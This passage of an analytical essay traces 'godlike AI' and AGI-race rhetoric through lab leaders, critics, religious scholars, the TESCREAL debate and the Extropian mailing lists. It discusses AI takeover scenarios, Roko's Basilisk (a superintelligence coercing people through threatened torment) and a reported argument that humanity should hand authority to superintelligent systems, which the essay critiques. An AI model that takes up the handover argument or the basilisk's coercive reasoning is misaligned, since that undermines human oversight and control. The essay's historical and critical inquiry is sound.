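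De Garis had predicted that some people would find artilects worthy of worship, and Levandowski, a well-known engineer, agreed. But the church held no regular services. He closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil rights charity, though he said in 2023 that he was reviving it. The church is better evidence of journalists' interests than of a religious movement among engineers.

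### "God-like AI" and the race

Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI start-ups, combined the rhetoric of godlike AI with that of a race in his Financial Times essay of 13 April 2023, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). He thought a three-letter acronym could not convey the enormity of AGI, so he called it "God-like AI". He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He wrote that it "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" (quoted in Longreads, 2023) and might make the human race obsolete or destroy it.

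Hogarth, like den Otter in 1999, used the comparison to argue against hurrying. However, the label implies great power, while the definition doesn't specify how much power the machine would have. People also learn by themselves, understand their surroundings and transform the world, so the definition relies mainly on the word "superintelligent" to set the machine apart. A reader who accepts that companies may soon build AGI could come to believe that they may soon build something close to all-powerful, a step that Bostrom had needed several chapters to argue for.

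Hogarth wanted to slow a race that was mainly between companies. He urged them to collaborate, to spend more on alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) and to accept some government oversight. He also described an "island", a secure site cut off from outside networks where experts would do all the work on God-like AI. Trying to build it anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing could leave the island until its makers had proved it safe. The plan would end the competition that makes developers cut corners, but only if every country capable of building God-like AI enforced the ban.

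His younger sister, a doctor, died of a brain tumour in 2015 while the family hoped for a new treatment. He also wrote that he understood why people want to believe in a machine that could solve such problems.

Two months later the British government appointed Hogarth to chair its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers may have chosen him for his knowledge of the industry rather than because they shared his view of AGI, but writing about God-like AI in a national newspaper had evidently not disqualified him from running a government body. His essay had also quoted Legg, a member of the early communities' circle, who warned in a 2011 LessWrong interview that AI was the century's greatest risk.

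### Lab leaders and their critics

In 2023 Musk's imagery for AI changed from demons to gods. In April he told Fox News that Larry Page of Google had wanted "digital god", Musk's phrase for superintelligence, as soon as possible. He was accusing Page of recklessness, and there is no evidence that Page used the phrase himself. That November an interviewer asked Musk about lawsuits over the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Half joking, he predicted that a digital god would exist before the courts decided, so people could ask it.

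That month Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI's one real product was "magic intelligence in the sky". But in September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that nothing about AI felt divine or spiritual to him.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that an old Anthropic planning slide, made public through a lawsuit, described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase makes the god both the ruler of people and their prisoner. Drexler had proposed such a box in 1986, and Vinge had doubted that it would hold. Whoever wrote the slide may have been joking, as Yudkowsky was when he called his 1998 design manual "Applied Theology". One phrase from several years ago cannot settle what Anthropic wants, but it shows that this language was used inside a leading laboratory.

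Amodei himself had objected to this tone in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wrote that many public figures in AI talked as if they had to bring about the future single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, or to see practical goals "in essentially religious terms". He also argued that intelligence alone could not make a machine all-powerful, because cells grow at their own speed, experiments take time and people have to agree to changes. Hanson and some of Yudkowsky's readers had raised similar doubts years earlier.

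Yet Amodei expected AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, and he took his title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which kindly machines watch over everyone. Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* remarked that he first called other AI chiefs too grandiose and then went "pretty big himself". The criticism is fair about the tone, but it leaves out his reasons for thinking AI's power would be limited, a limit that someone who expected a god would not accept.

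Critics have since turned the image of godlike AI against the people who build AI. A June 2026 headline in The New Republic, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*, presents the image as something a company wants the public to believe. In October, VandeHei (2026) called the laboratories' leaders gods in *How to think about the AI gods*, which ran under a picture of stone tablets with the ten commandments in binary code.

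### What scholars of religion found

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He also spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec worked, and published his main findings in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010).

In the ancient texts, believers feel out of place in a world divided between good and evil. They expect God to soon overthrow their oppressors, replace the world with a perfect one and raise the righteous in glorious new bodies. Geraci found the same structure in the books on robots. In those books, the enemy is the weak and mortal body, evolution or the steady growth of computing, rather than God, guarantees the outcome, and people get new bodies by uploading their minds. He also argued that such promises help researchers win prestige and money.

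The comparison fits the books Geraci chose well, but they were among the most dramatic in the field, and he found much less of this thinking in everyday robotics research. It fits Yudkowsky's later writing less closely, because a religious apocalypse ends in certain victory for the good, whereas from 2004 Yudkowsky expected everyone to die unless a careful project finished first.

For her research, the anthropologist Beth Singler joined the discussions at a two-day transhumanist conference of about 60 people in Britain, and read LessWrong mostly without taking part. At the conference she suggested that the group's search for an ultimate ethical truth sounded rather like talk about a deity, which members strongly denied. She thought they were drawing on religious language anyway, perhaps without realising it.

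LessWrong's 2016 survey suggests a simple reason why they might. Of respondents to its religion question, 84.2% held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without any. If the same people answered both parts, at least 54% had left a religious background, so they would have known stories about judgement and salvation from home.

Singler's best-known example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong member called Roko posted in July 2010. It runs roughly as follows:

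- A future superintelligence wants to prevent as much suffering as possible, so it would prefer people in the past to have built it sooner.
- It cannot change the past. But people who expect it to punish anyone who knew about it and didn't help may start helping now.
- It might therefore carry out the punishment, by recreating those people's minds in a computer and tormenting them.
- Anyone who has read the argument now knows about it, and so is at risk. A basilisk is a mythical creature that kills people who look at it.

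The argument is weak. Once the superintelligence exists, tormenting people cannot make it arrive earlier, and the threat has no effect on someone who ignores it. A different AI could also punish everyone who did help. The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. Another god might punish that belief.

Yudkowsky banned the subject. He wrote that Roko's post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and ended his announcement with "KILLTHREAD", the command he remembered from SL4. The ban made the argument famous. Some members noticed its resemblance to Pascal's wager, and others said they had heard a similar argument in Sunday school. Critics suspected a scheme to frighten people into donating to Yudkowsky's institute, though a ban would make little sense if he wanted the story to spread.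 The evidence of harm comes mainly from Yudkowsky, and nobody knows how many readers took the threat seriously.

Roko's basilisk reached at least one head of an AI company. By several accounts, Musk met the musician Grimes in 2018 because both had thought of the pun "Rococo Basilisk", which she had used for a character in a 2015 video. The pun shows that he knew the story, though he may not have believed it.

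Chatbots now reproduce this imagery too. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) analysed two long conversations that Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. He steered the program towards consciousness and the end of the world, and at one point it described a "god-like intelligence" that lights up the cosmos. Shanahan and Singler traced such images to scripture, new religious movements, science fiction and the writings of little-known online communities, though they could identify only likely sources because Anthropic does not publish its training data. Shanahan had asked for role play, so the conversations show what the program had learned to imitate and are not evidence that it believes any of it.

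None of these findings shows that a forecast about AI is false. J. Robert Oppenheimer named the first atomic test Trinity and later said that it had reminded him of a line of Hindu scripture, but these religious associations had no bearing on whether the bomb worked. The resemblance to religion can, however, weaken trust in a forecaster. Someone who longs to escape death has a motive to believe in a machine that will abolish it, whether or not the evidence is good, and Yudkowsky suspected this of himself in 1998. That is grounds for checking the forecaster's reasons more carefully, but whether the forecast is right still depends on those reasons and on what the machines can do. Mills reports that by November 2026 major breakthroughs in mathematics were convincing people inside the companies that superintelligence was imminent, and whether they are right does not depend on how closely their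 belief resembles the Book of Revelation.

### Who should decide?

In late 2026 the public argument about godlike AI turned to authority, which a god usually has as well as power. On 30 October Pope Leo XIV (2026) addressed AI researchers at the Vatican in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. One of the organisers was the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that, by its own account, Tallinn helped to found. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the participants.

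The Pope told them that the future of AI is not predetermined, and that people who see its development merely as a race to win may forget those left behind. He said machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could hide human responsibility and leave anyone harmed by a machine facing "a faceless entity". He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control.

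His point about responsibility holds even if machines become far more capable than people, because a victim still needs someone who can be held accountable for the harm. Calling AI a tool does less to address den Otter's old fear, since a machine without experiences or legal rights could still be too powerful to stop. The Pope relied on institutions to deal with that danger. The Associated Press reported in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) that he considered the most urgent challenge to be the need for international bodies to put ethical principles into practice.

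A few weeks later the heads of AI companies were arguing over the same question. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for "all agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems.

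Their argument starts from self-driving cars. If the figures show that a computer causes fewer deaths than human drivers, people should drive less. Likewise, if an AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it decide is irrational or even unethical. The argument is strong for driving, where everybody agrees that fewer deaths are better and the passenger still chooses the destination. It is much weaker for government, because people disagree about what the goals should be, and statistics can't settle that disagreement.

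Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that Axios stood by the story it had published. Amodei opposed letting AI govern society, but had mixed views on leaving it to complete a task such as designing a cancer drug.

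His earlier remarks mostly fit this distinction. The Straits Times quotes his 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders, and they'll be ordering humans" around. According to Mills, he was describing a laboratory where an AI takes the professor's place and directs the researchers. Without that context, the quotation sounds like a forecast of machine rule. Two other statements are harder to classify as single tasks. In his 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems might distribute resources based on what they thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps by a standard derived from human values. In February 2026 he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, whereas the Pope wanted states to move towards a ban on such weapons.

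The remark about weapons also shows how a race can lead people to give up control even if nobody wants machines to rule. Each side delegates a little more to machines because it fears the other will, as Vinge had said of automation in general.

In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reported that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Amodei wrote that they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reported that Suleyman, now the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. All these companies sell software that does more and more work without supervision, so their leaders disagree less about what to build than their statements suggest. The leaders also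 had commercial reasons to speak up, since some privately worried that talk of a handover was feeding a public backlash, and Anthropic had gone public the week before.

That week, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Musk repeated his view that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors".

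The hardest case for Amodei's distinction is building AI itself. Writing a piece of software is a task, but a company that hands over enough of those tasks to AI may no longer understand or direct what it is making. Amodei accepted that this work might need limits but did not say where they should be. He said he did not expect it to be safe for Claude, Anthropic's model, to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

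## How much did the early communities cause?

Critics, founders and former list members have tried to explain how talk of a race to godlike AI spread from a few mailing lists to the heads of companies. Some doubt that it came from the lists at all. Their explanations overlap, so many facts fit several equally well. The most useful facts are those that only one explanation predicts, such as a date, an odd phrase or a particular friendship.

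### One movement with seven names

In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they hold largely responsible for the pursuit of AGI: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Goertzel's hope that people will merge with technology and spread through the universe. Rationalism is the movement that formed around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Torres used to be a longtermist and is now an "ardent apostate", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

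Torres set out the case in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and described the seven as "a single entity extended across time". Each grew out of earlier ones, and the same people were often involved. Bostrom is the best example. He wrote for the Extropians list, his institute in Oxford shared offices with the main organisation in effective altruism, and he helped to found longtermism. According to Torres, followers of all seven look forward to a future in which people or their successors become immortal, redesign themselves and settle space in their trillions. A superintelligent AGI is the most direct way to reach that future, so anyone who wants it to happen has a reason to build one even without demand from customers.

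The thesis that the early communities helped cause the AGI race fits DeepMind best. In an interview in Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google want profits, but asked why DeepMind had formed. In 2010 there was no market for AGI, and the subject embarrassed most researchers, but not Legg, who had worked for Goertzel. The date and the personal ties both fit the thesis, although Torres exaggerated one tie by saying that Legg had received $100,000 from a Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, ten times the prize recorded in Legg's Wikipedia entry.

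The thesis is much weaker where it treats acquaintance as influence. In the Truthdig article, Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of these ideologies, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. By the looser definition, a person who signs up for cryonics and donates to an effective altruist charity qualifies even with no opinion about AGI. Torres also counts the $180 million Altman put into a company that hopes to lengthen human life as transhumanism, though the desire to live longer is older than transhumanism.

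Sirius asked how many people in Silicon Valley's boardrooms believed all this. Torres conceded that many of them wouldn't use the word "transhumanist", but had a "strong suspicion" that they were immersed in such beliefs. Globaia, in its digest of Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper, likewise notes that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. That may be true, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because if the beliefs are everywhere, nobody can tell whether a person got them from the Extropians or from another source, such as a film.

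In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, objects that the label merges people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will lead to deaths. Brennan grants that the two share some assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, and it would be strange to explain a particular law by that shared belief. It is similarly strange to explain the AGI race by premises that its opponents also accept.

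Torres calls this a family dispute and told Religion News Service that the two camps have the same ultimate goal but differ over timing. That difference is central to a race, because someone who wants AGI in a century, once it is safe, has no reason to hurry.

The thesis also doesn't easily explain when the race began. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled that more than ten years earlier the people who talked this way were "fringe", and that many AI researchers laughed when Musk compared AI to the devil. An ideology that had existed since the late 1980s cannot by itself explain a change in the 2010s. By then, neural networks had started to work and rich donors had arrived. The ideology may still explain who was ready to take advantage of these developments.

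The founders' vocabulary suggests that they inherited only some of the early communities' ideas. They used "AGI", "singularity" and "superintelligence", but "Power", "Sysop" and "seed AI" never caught on. The politics changed too. The Extropians told one another to avoid paying "tax-extortion" and planned a community offshore, according to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*. Anyone who had inherited those politics unchanged would be very unlikely to want a government programme to build AGI.

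Gebru and Torres's paper also traces the values behind AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, explains this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Torres also found a racist e-mail that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list, and Bostrom apologised for a slur in it. This history is a reason to ask whose lives the builders of AGI would value. It does less to explain the rush to build AGI, because OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about beating Google, not about eugenics.

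Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out parts of AI's history that do not fit. One such part is that the scientists who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s already hoped to reproduce every aspect of human intelligence, decades before the Extropians.

### A very small fandom

Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, criticised the same people from 2007, while some of the lists were still active. He objected to what he called "superlative" talk about technology. He argued that superintelligence, endless life and limitless abundance were the traditional attributes of God in technical form, and that debating them distracted people from asking who pays for real technologies and who benefits. He also thought a small group with unusual beliefs might respond to ridicule by keeping its oddest beliefs quiet to gain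 respectability, or by drawing closer together and becoming more authoritarian.

In *The Funhouse Mirror Has Two Faces* (December 2013), Carrico dismissed talk of a growing international movement and called transhumanism "a minute, marginal, minority subculture or fandom", just as it had been twenty or forty years earlier. By then Thiel and Tallinn had invested in DeepMind, which Google bought the following month. Carrico was probably right about the movement's size, but a small movement can still matter if a couple of its wealthy contacts want to invest in a company.

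His criticism is also a problem for Torres's argument. A fandom that small could have influenced an industry only through a few people, so critics should be able to name them and show what each one took from it. They can do this for Legg, and up to a point for Altman, but not for the officials who drew up China's plan or the American chip controls. Carrico was also unsure where the subculture began, and suggested a cryonics institute, a society for space colonies and MIT's Media Lab as possible origins, along with More's Extropy Institute. If he was right, people could have picked up these hopes in several places without reading a mailing list.

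### Warnings that backfired

Torres cites Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky as a link between OpenAI and the seven ideologies. The tribute is better evidence for a different explanation, that people who warned about superintelligence ended up recruiting others to build it.

Any warning that a superintelligent machine could take over the world has to convince people that somebody could build one, so it can also promote the technology. Some listeners may believe the machine is possible but ignore the danger. Others may believe both and decide that the safest thing is to build it before anyone worse does. Hanson raised part of this problem in 2008, when he compared announcing such a plan to a declaration of total war, so the risk was visible in advance.

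If this explanation is right, we would expect worried people to have founded the laboratories soon after hearing the warnings. That is roughly what happened with OpenAI. Musk and Altman both recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the year before Altman proposed the new lab. His stated reason was fear of Google rather than a wish to colonize space. In its charter, OpenAI then warned about a race without time for safety, using the language of Bostrom's book rather than that of the Extropians' magazine. Anthropic's founders repeated the pattern in 2021, when they left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough and began to compete with it.

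An essay in The New Atlantis had made the harsher claim that self-described responsible transhumanists such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom in effect served as a disinformation campaign for other transhumanists. They could have done this unintentionally, since a sober book by an Oxford philosopher can make an idea respectable even if its author hopes to alarm readers.

However, "backfired" is the wrong word for the earliest link, because when Yudkowsky appealed for "Internet tycoons" in 1999, he wanted them to speed AI up. Thiel's investment in DeepMind, which came about through the Singularity Institute's conference, was close to what Yudkowsky had asked for, except that the money went to somebody else's project. By then Yudkowsky wanted careless projects to slow down, but the network he had built to speed AI up still connected AI projects with investors.

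The early communities' influence also explains less of what happened later. Google was already spending heavily on AI because AI improved its products. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and the many companies that followed could see that AI was powerful and that people wanted a chatbot without reading Bostrom. If Altman was sincere in writing that nobody could stop AI, he might have wanted to compete with Google even if he had never read any warnings.

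People who issue warnings have little control over how others act on them. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home. The man charged with the attack had named Yudkowsky as an influence, though his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and said that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen blamed the people who had predicted the apocalypse.

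### The same talk from other sources

The rhetoric about an AGI race and godlike AI might have arisen without the early mailing lists. Soldiers fear falling behind, companies want to beat competitors, and novelists had spent decades writing about machines that rule the world. If these sources were enough to produce the rhetoric, it should appear before the lists existed and among people who never read them.

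Rhetoric about an AI race and godlike AI also appeared outside the early online communities. Cade predicted in 1966 that the nation with a superhuman machine would dominate the rest. De Garis described both an arms race and "superbeings" in an essay he wrote in 1989, about two years before the Extropians list opened. Putin had no known contact with any of these groups when he said that the leader in AI would rule the world.

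Many of the founders' images also came from popular culture, which offered plenty of grand comparisons. Musk spoke of demons, *Star Trek* and Tolkien's ring. The $500 billion American data-centre project that President Trump endorsed in 2025 is called Stargate, after a science-fiction franchise.

Rivalry between countries readily produces a race for AI, but a race for AGI seems to require something more. Japan and the United States competed hard through state AI programmes in the 1980s, but neither government set out to build a superintelligence. China's 2017 AI plan did not aim to build one either.

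Companies differ in a similar way. DeepMind and OpenAI had ties to the online communities and aimed for AGI from the start. Facebook opened a research laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a leading neural-network researcher without such ties, and Mark Zuckerberg did not make general intelligence the company's stated goal until January 2024. This gap suggests that the ties made a difference. DeepSeek's founder aimed for AGI without any known tie, but he started the company in 2023, after OpenAI had made the goal famous.

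Some arguments are also so specific that they are unlikely to have come from a shared source such as *Terminator*, where a person can get the general idea of a dangerous machine. In 2016, for example, Hassabis e-mailed Musk the argument that publishing AI research becomes dangerous if takeoff is fast. The argument came from a blog in Yudkowsky's circle, and Hassabis included the link.

### Promises that attract money

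Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that talk of AGI lasts because it keeps bringing in capital and attention. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so it is nearly impossible to show that the promise has failed.

The paper lists four things about AGI that remain uncertain: what it is, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money. Each uncertainty helps people raise funds. A company that promises AGI can change the definition or move the date, whereas one that promises better insulin fails visibly if the insulin doesn't work. According to reports the paper cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved when it had generated at least $100 billion in profits, a test that includes no measure of mental ability.

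It is also uncertain who would govern AGI, whether one country would use it to dominate others, and whether people would survive it. These questions keep officials and journalists interested. Frightening predictions therefore hold their attention as well as hopeful ones do, which would explain why the same executives make both. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists make the problem worse because they look for the chance of enormous growth and encourage founders to overpromise.

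On this view, AGI talk should spread when companies need money, and the record fits reasonably well. The paper dates the term's move into the mainstream to OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company the next year, and in April 2025 it raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round by any private technology start-up. As early as 2015, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought a smaller figure would sound hopeless.

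Unlike a shared ideology, money also explains why the race was to build AI in particular. The Extropians were as excited about nanotechnology, cryonics and uploading as they were about AI, and in 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive first. If these enthusiasms had been driving events, they should have produced several races, but no comparable race to build molecular assemblers followed. Investors backed AI because it had begun to yield working products.

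Hype is a poor explanation of where the ideas came from, since hardly anyone on the lists in 1996 had a company to promote. Calling the ideas hype also implies that the speakers need not believe what they say, and comparing their public and private statements is one way to check that. When Musk wrote to his colleagues in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", he had no investor to impress because he was giving the money himself. Legg's forecasts are also hard to explain as hype. The paper cites his 2011 forecast as evidence that predictions keep shifting, often with funding cycles, but Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since before DeepMind existed.

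The paper's chronology is inconsistent in places. It puts an open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, but dates the letter 22 March, nearly eight weeks before the hearing.

Its central claim, that nobody can verify the promises in the present, has not held up well. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly complained that companies presented AGI as the next step "with little proof, beyond speculation". AI systems have since made major breakthroughs in mathematics, so investors who paid for machines that could do difficult intellectual work were paying for something real. The vague definition of AGI may still have helped the companies raise money before they had these results.

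### What former members remember

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More, all once prominent on the Extropians list, met online to debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the event from the point of view of another list veteran, who is firmly pro-AI.

More argued that not using AGI would be dangerous, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI might prevent it. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, since nobody can inspect how such systems work. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He demanded perfect safety, while the others preferred several imperfect layers of protection. Vita-More told them that they had known each other for decades and were "not aligned".

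These people shared a list for years but reached opposite conclusions about the most important question discussed there, which counts against any simple story in which the list gave its members one set of beliefs about AI. They were still debating the same subjects, though, as Mindplex noted with pleasure. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post introducing two essays on the group, reports similar surprise at how much of today's debate about AI risk was already present in 1996. This shows that the subjects lasted and that a few of the same people kept debating them, but not that anyone else learned the subjects from these people.

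A founder's recollection of what influenced him twenty years ago deserves some caution, since even the participants can't settle who came up with the field's best-known thought experiment. During the debate, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that he might have invented the paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom, who made it famous, had written in 1998 about a universe of park benches.

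More himself has become less excited about AI. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco recounts that More doubts whether large language models will lead to superintelligence or cure ageing soon. More also pointed out that regulation and culture often slow the spread of new technology. Prisco used to find the Extropians' timelines too optimistic but has become more optimistic himself. He named cryptocurrency and smart contracts as examples of what the movement had correctly anticipated.

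The evidence that the early communities influenced cryptocurrency is much better than the evidence that they influenced AI. The 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin cites Wei Dai, who belonged to the Extropians' circle, and Hal Finney received the first Bitcoin payment. In AI, the nearest equivalents are Legg's career and Altman's acknowledgements. No government document on the AGI race cites the lists the way the Bitcoin paper cites Dai.

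Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from 2007 to 2010, remembers people talking mostly about longer lives and enhanced bodies. When he warned the organisation behind the magazine that he was a leftist with a libertarian streak, one member said he was too. Torres agreed that the movement was varied but said its worst ideas had become its most influential. Sirius suspected that Thiel and Musk had changed the movement by joining it, because they became its public voice and attracted people who shared their politics. If he is right, Silicon Valley also influenced the transhumanists.

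### Without the lists

Most of the technology would exist even if nobody had started the Extropians list or SL4. Chip makers developed graphics processors for video games, and university researchers outside these groups spent decades on neural networks. Google and Facebook would still have wanted better search results and advertisements. The United States and China would still be rivals. The Extropians who predicted in August 1999 that governments would take over AI had no known readers in government.

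The communities' effect on the companies is harder to judge because it passed through several uncertain steps. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that DeepMind had a 40% chance of failing without the money it found through the Singularity Institute's conference, and that if it had failed, there was a 50% chance that nobody would have started OpenAI. Losing the conference would then have had a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) of preventing OpenAI.

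But the communities also reached Altman through Bostrom's book. Suppose there was a 30% chance that he would not have acted without it. If the two routes were independent, the chance that OpenAI would exist without either would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and the chance that it would not would be 44%. So each added link weakens a chain of influence, but several weak chains can together have a strong effect. The routes were not actually independent, because Altman read Bostrom while he was worrying about DeepMind. Bostrom might also have written much the same book without the communities, after finding Good and Vinge in a library.

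If one of the AGI companies had never been founded, AGI would have been delayed by less time than it took someone to found a replacement. Sutskever argued in 2017 that the speed of computers limits what researchers can discover. If so, a laboratory that opened three years later would have started with better chips and made up some of the lost time. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to speed up AGI may therefore be right about when people started working on it but exaggerate how much sooner they would finish.

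Without the early communities, the words would have been slightly different. People might now be talking about a race to "human-level AI", since "AGI" spread from Goertzel's circle. They could still have compared AI to gods and demons. The claim that a short lead could decide everything permanently is more likely to have been missing from policy debates, or to have arrived later. Cade had published a version of it, but the version that people in Washington read in 2024 came from Aschenbrenner, who had learned the subject among AI safety researchers.

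The lists probably made the most difference to that research. Good had worried about controlling such machines in 1959, but for four decades hardly anyone took up the problem as a job. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their colleagues did so while AI was still too weak to be dangerous, and Legg and Amodei knew their arguments before running laboratories. Without them, somebody would surely have started to study the problem once powerful systems began to misbehave, but those researchers would have started from nothing, in companies that were already competing.
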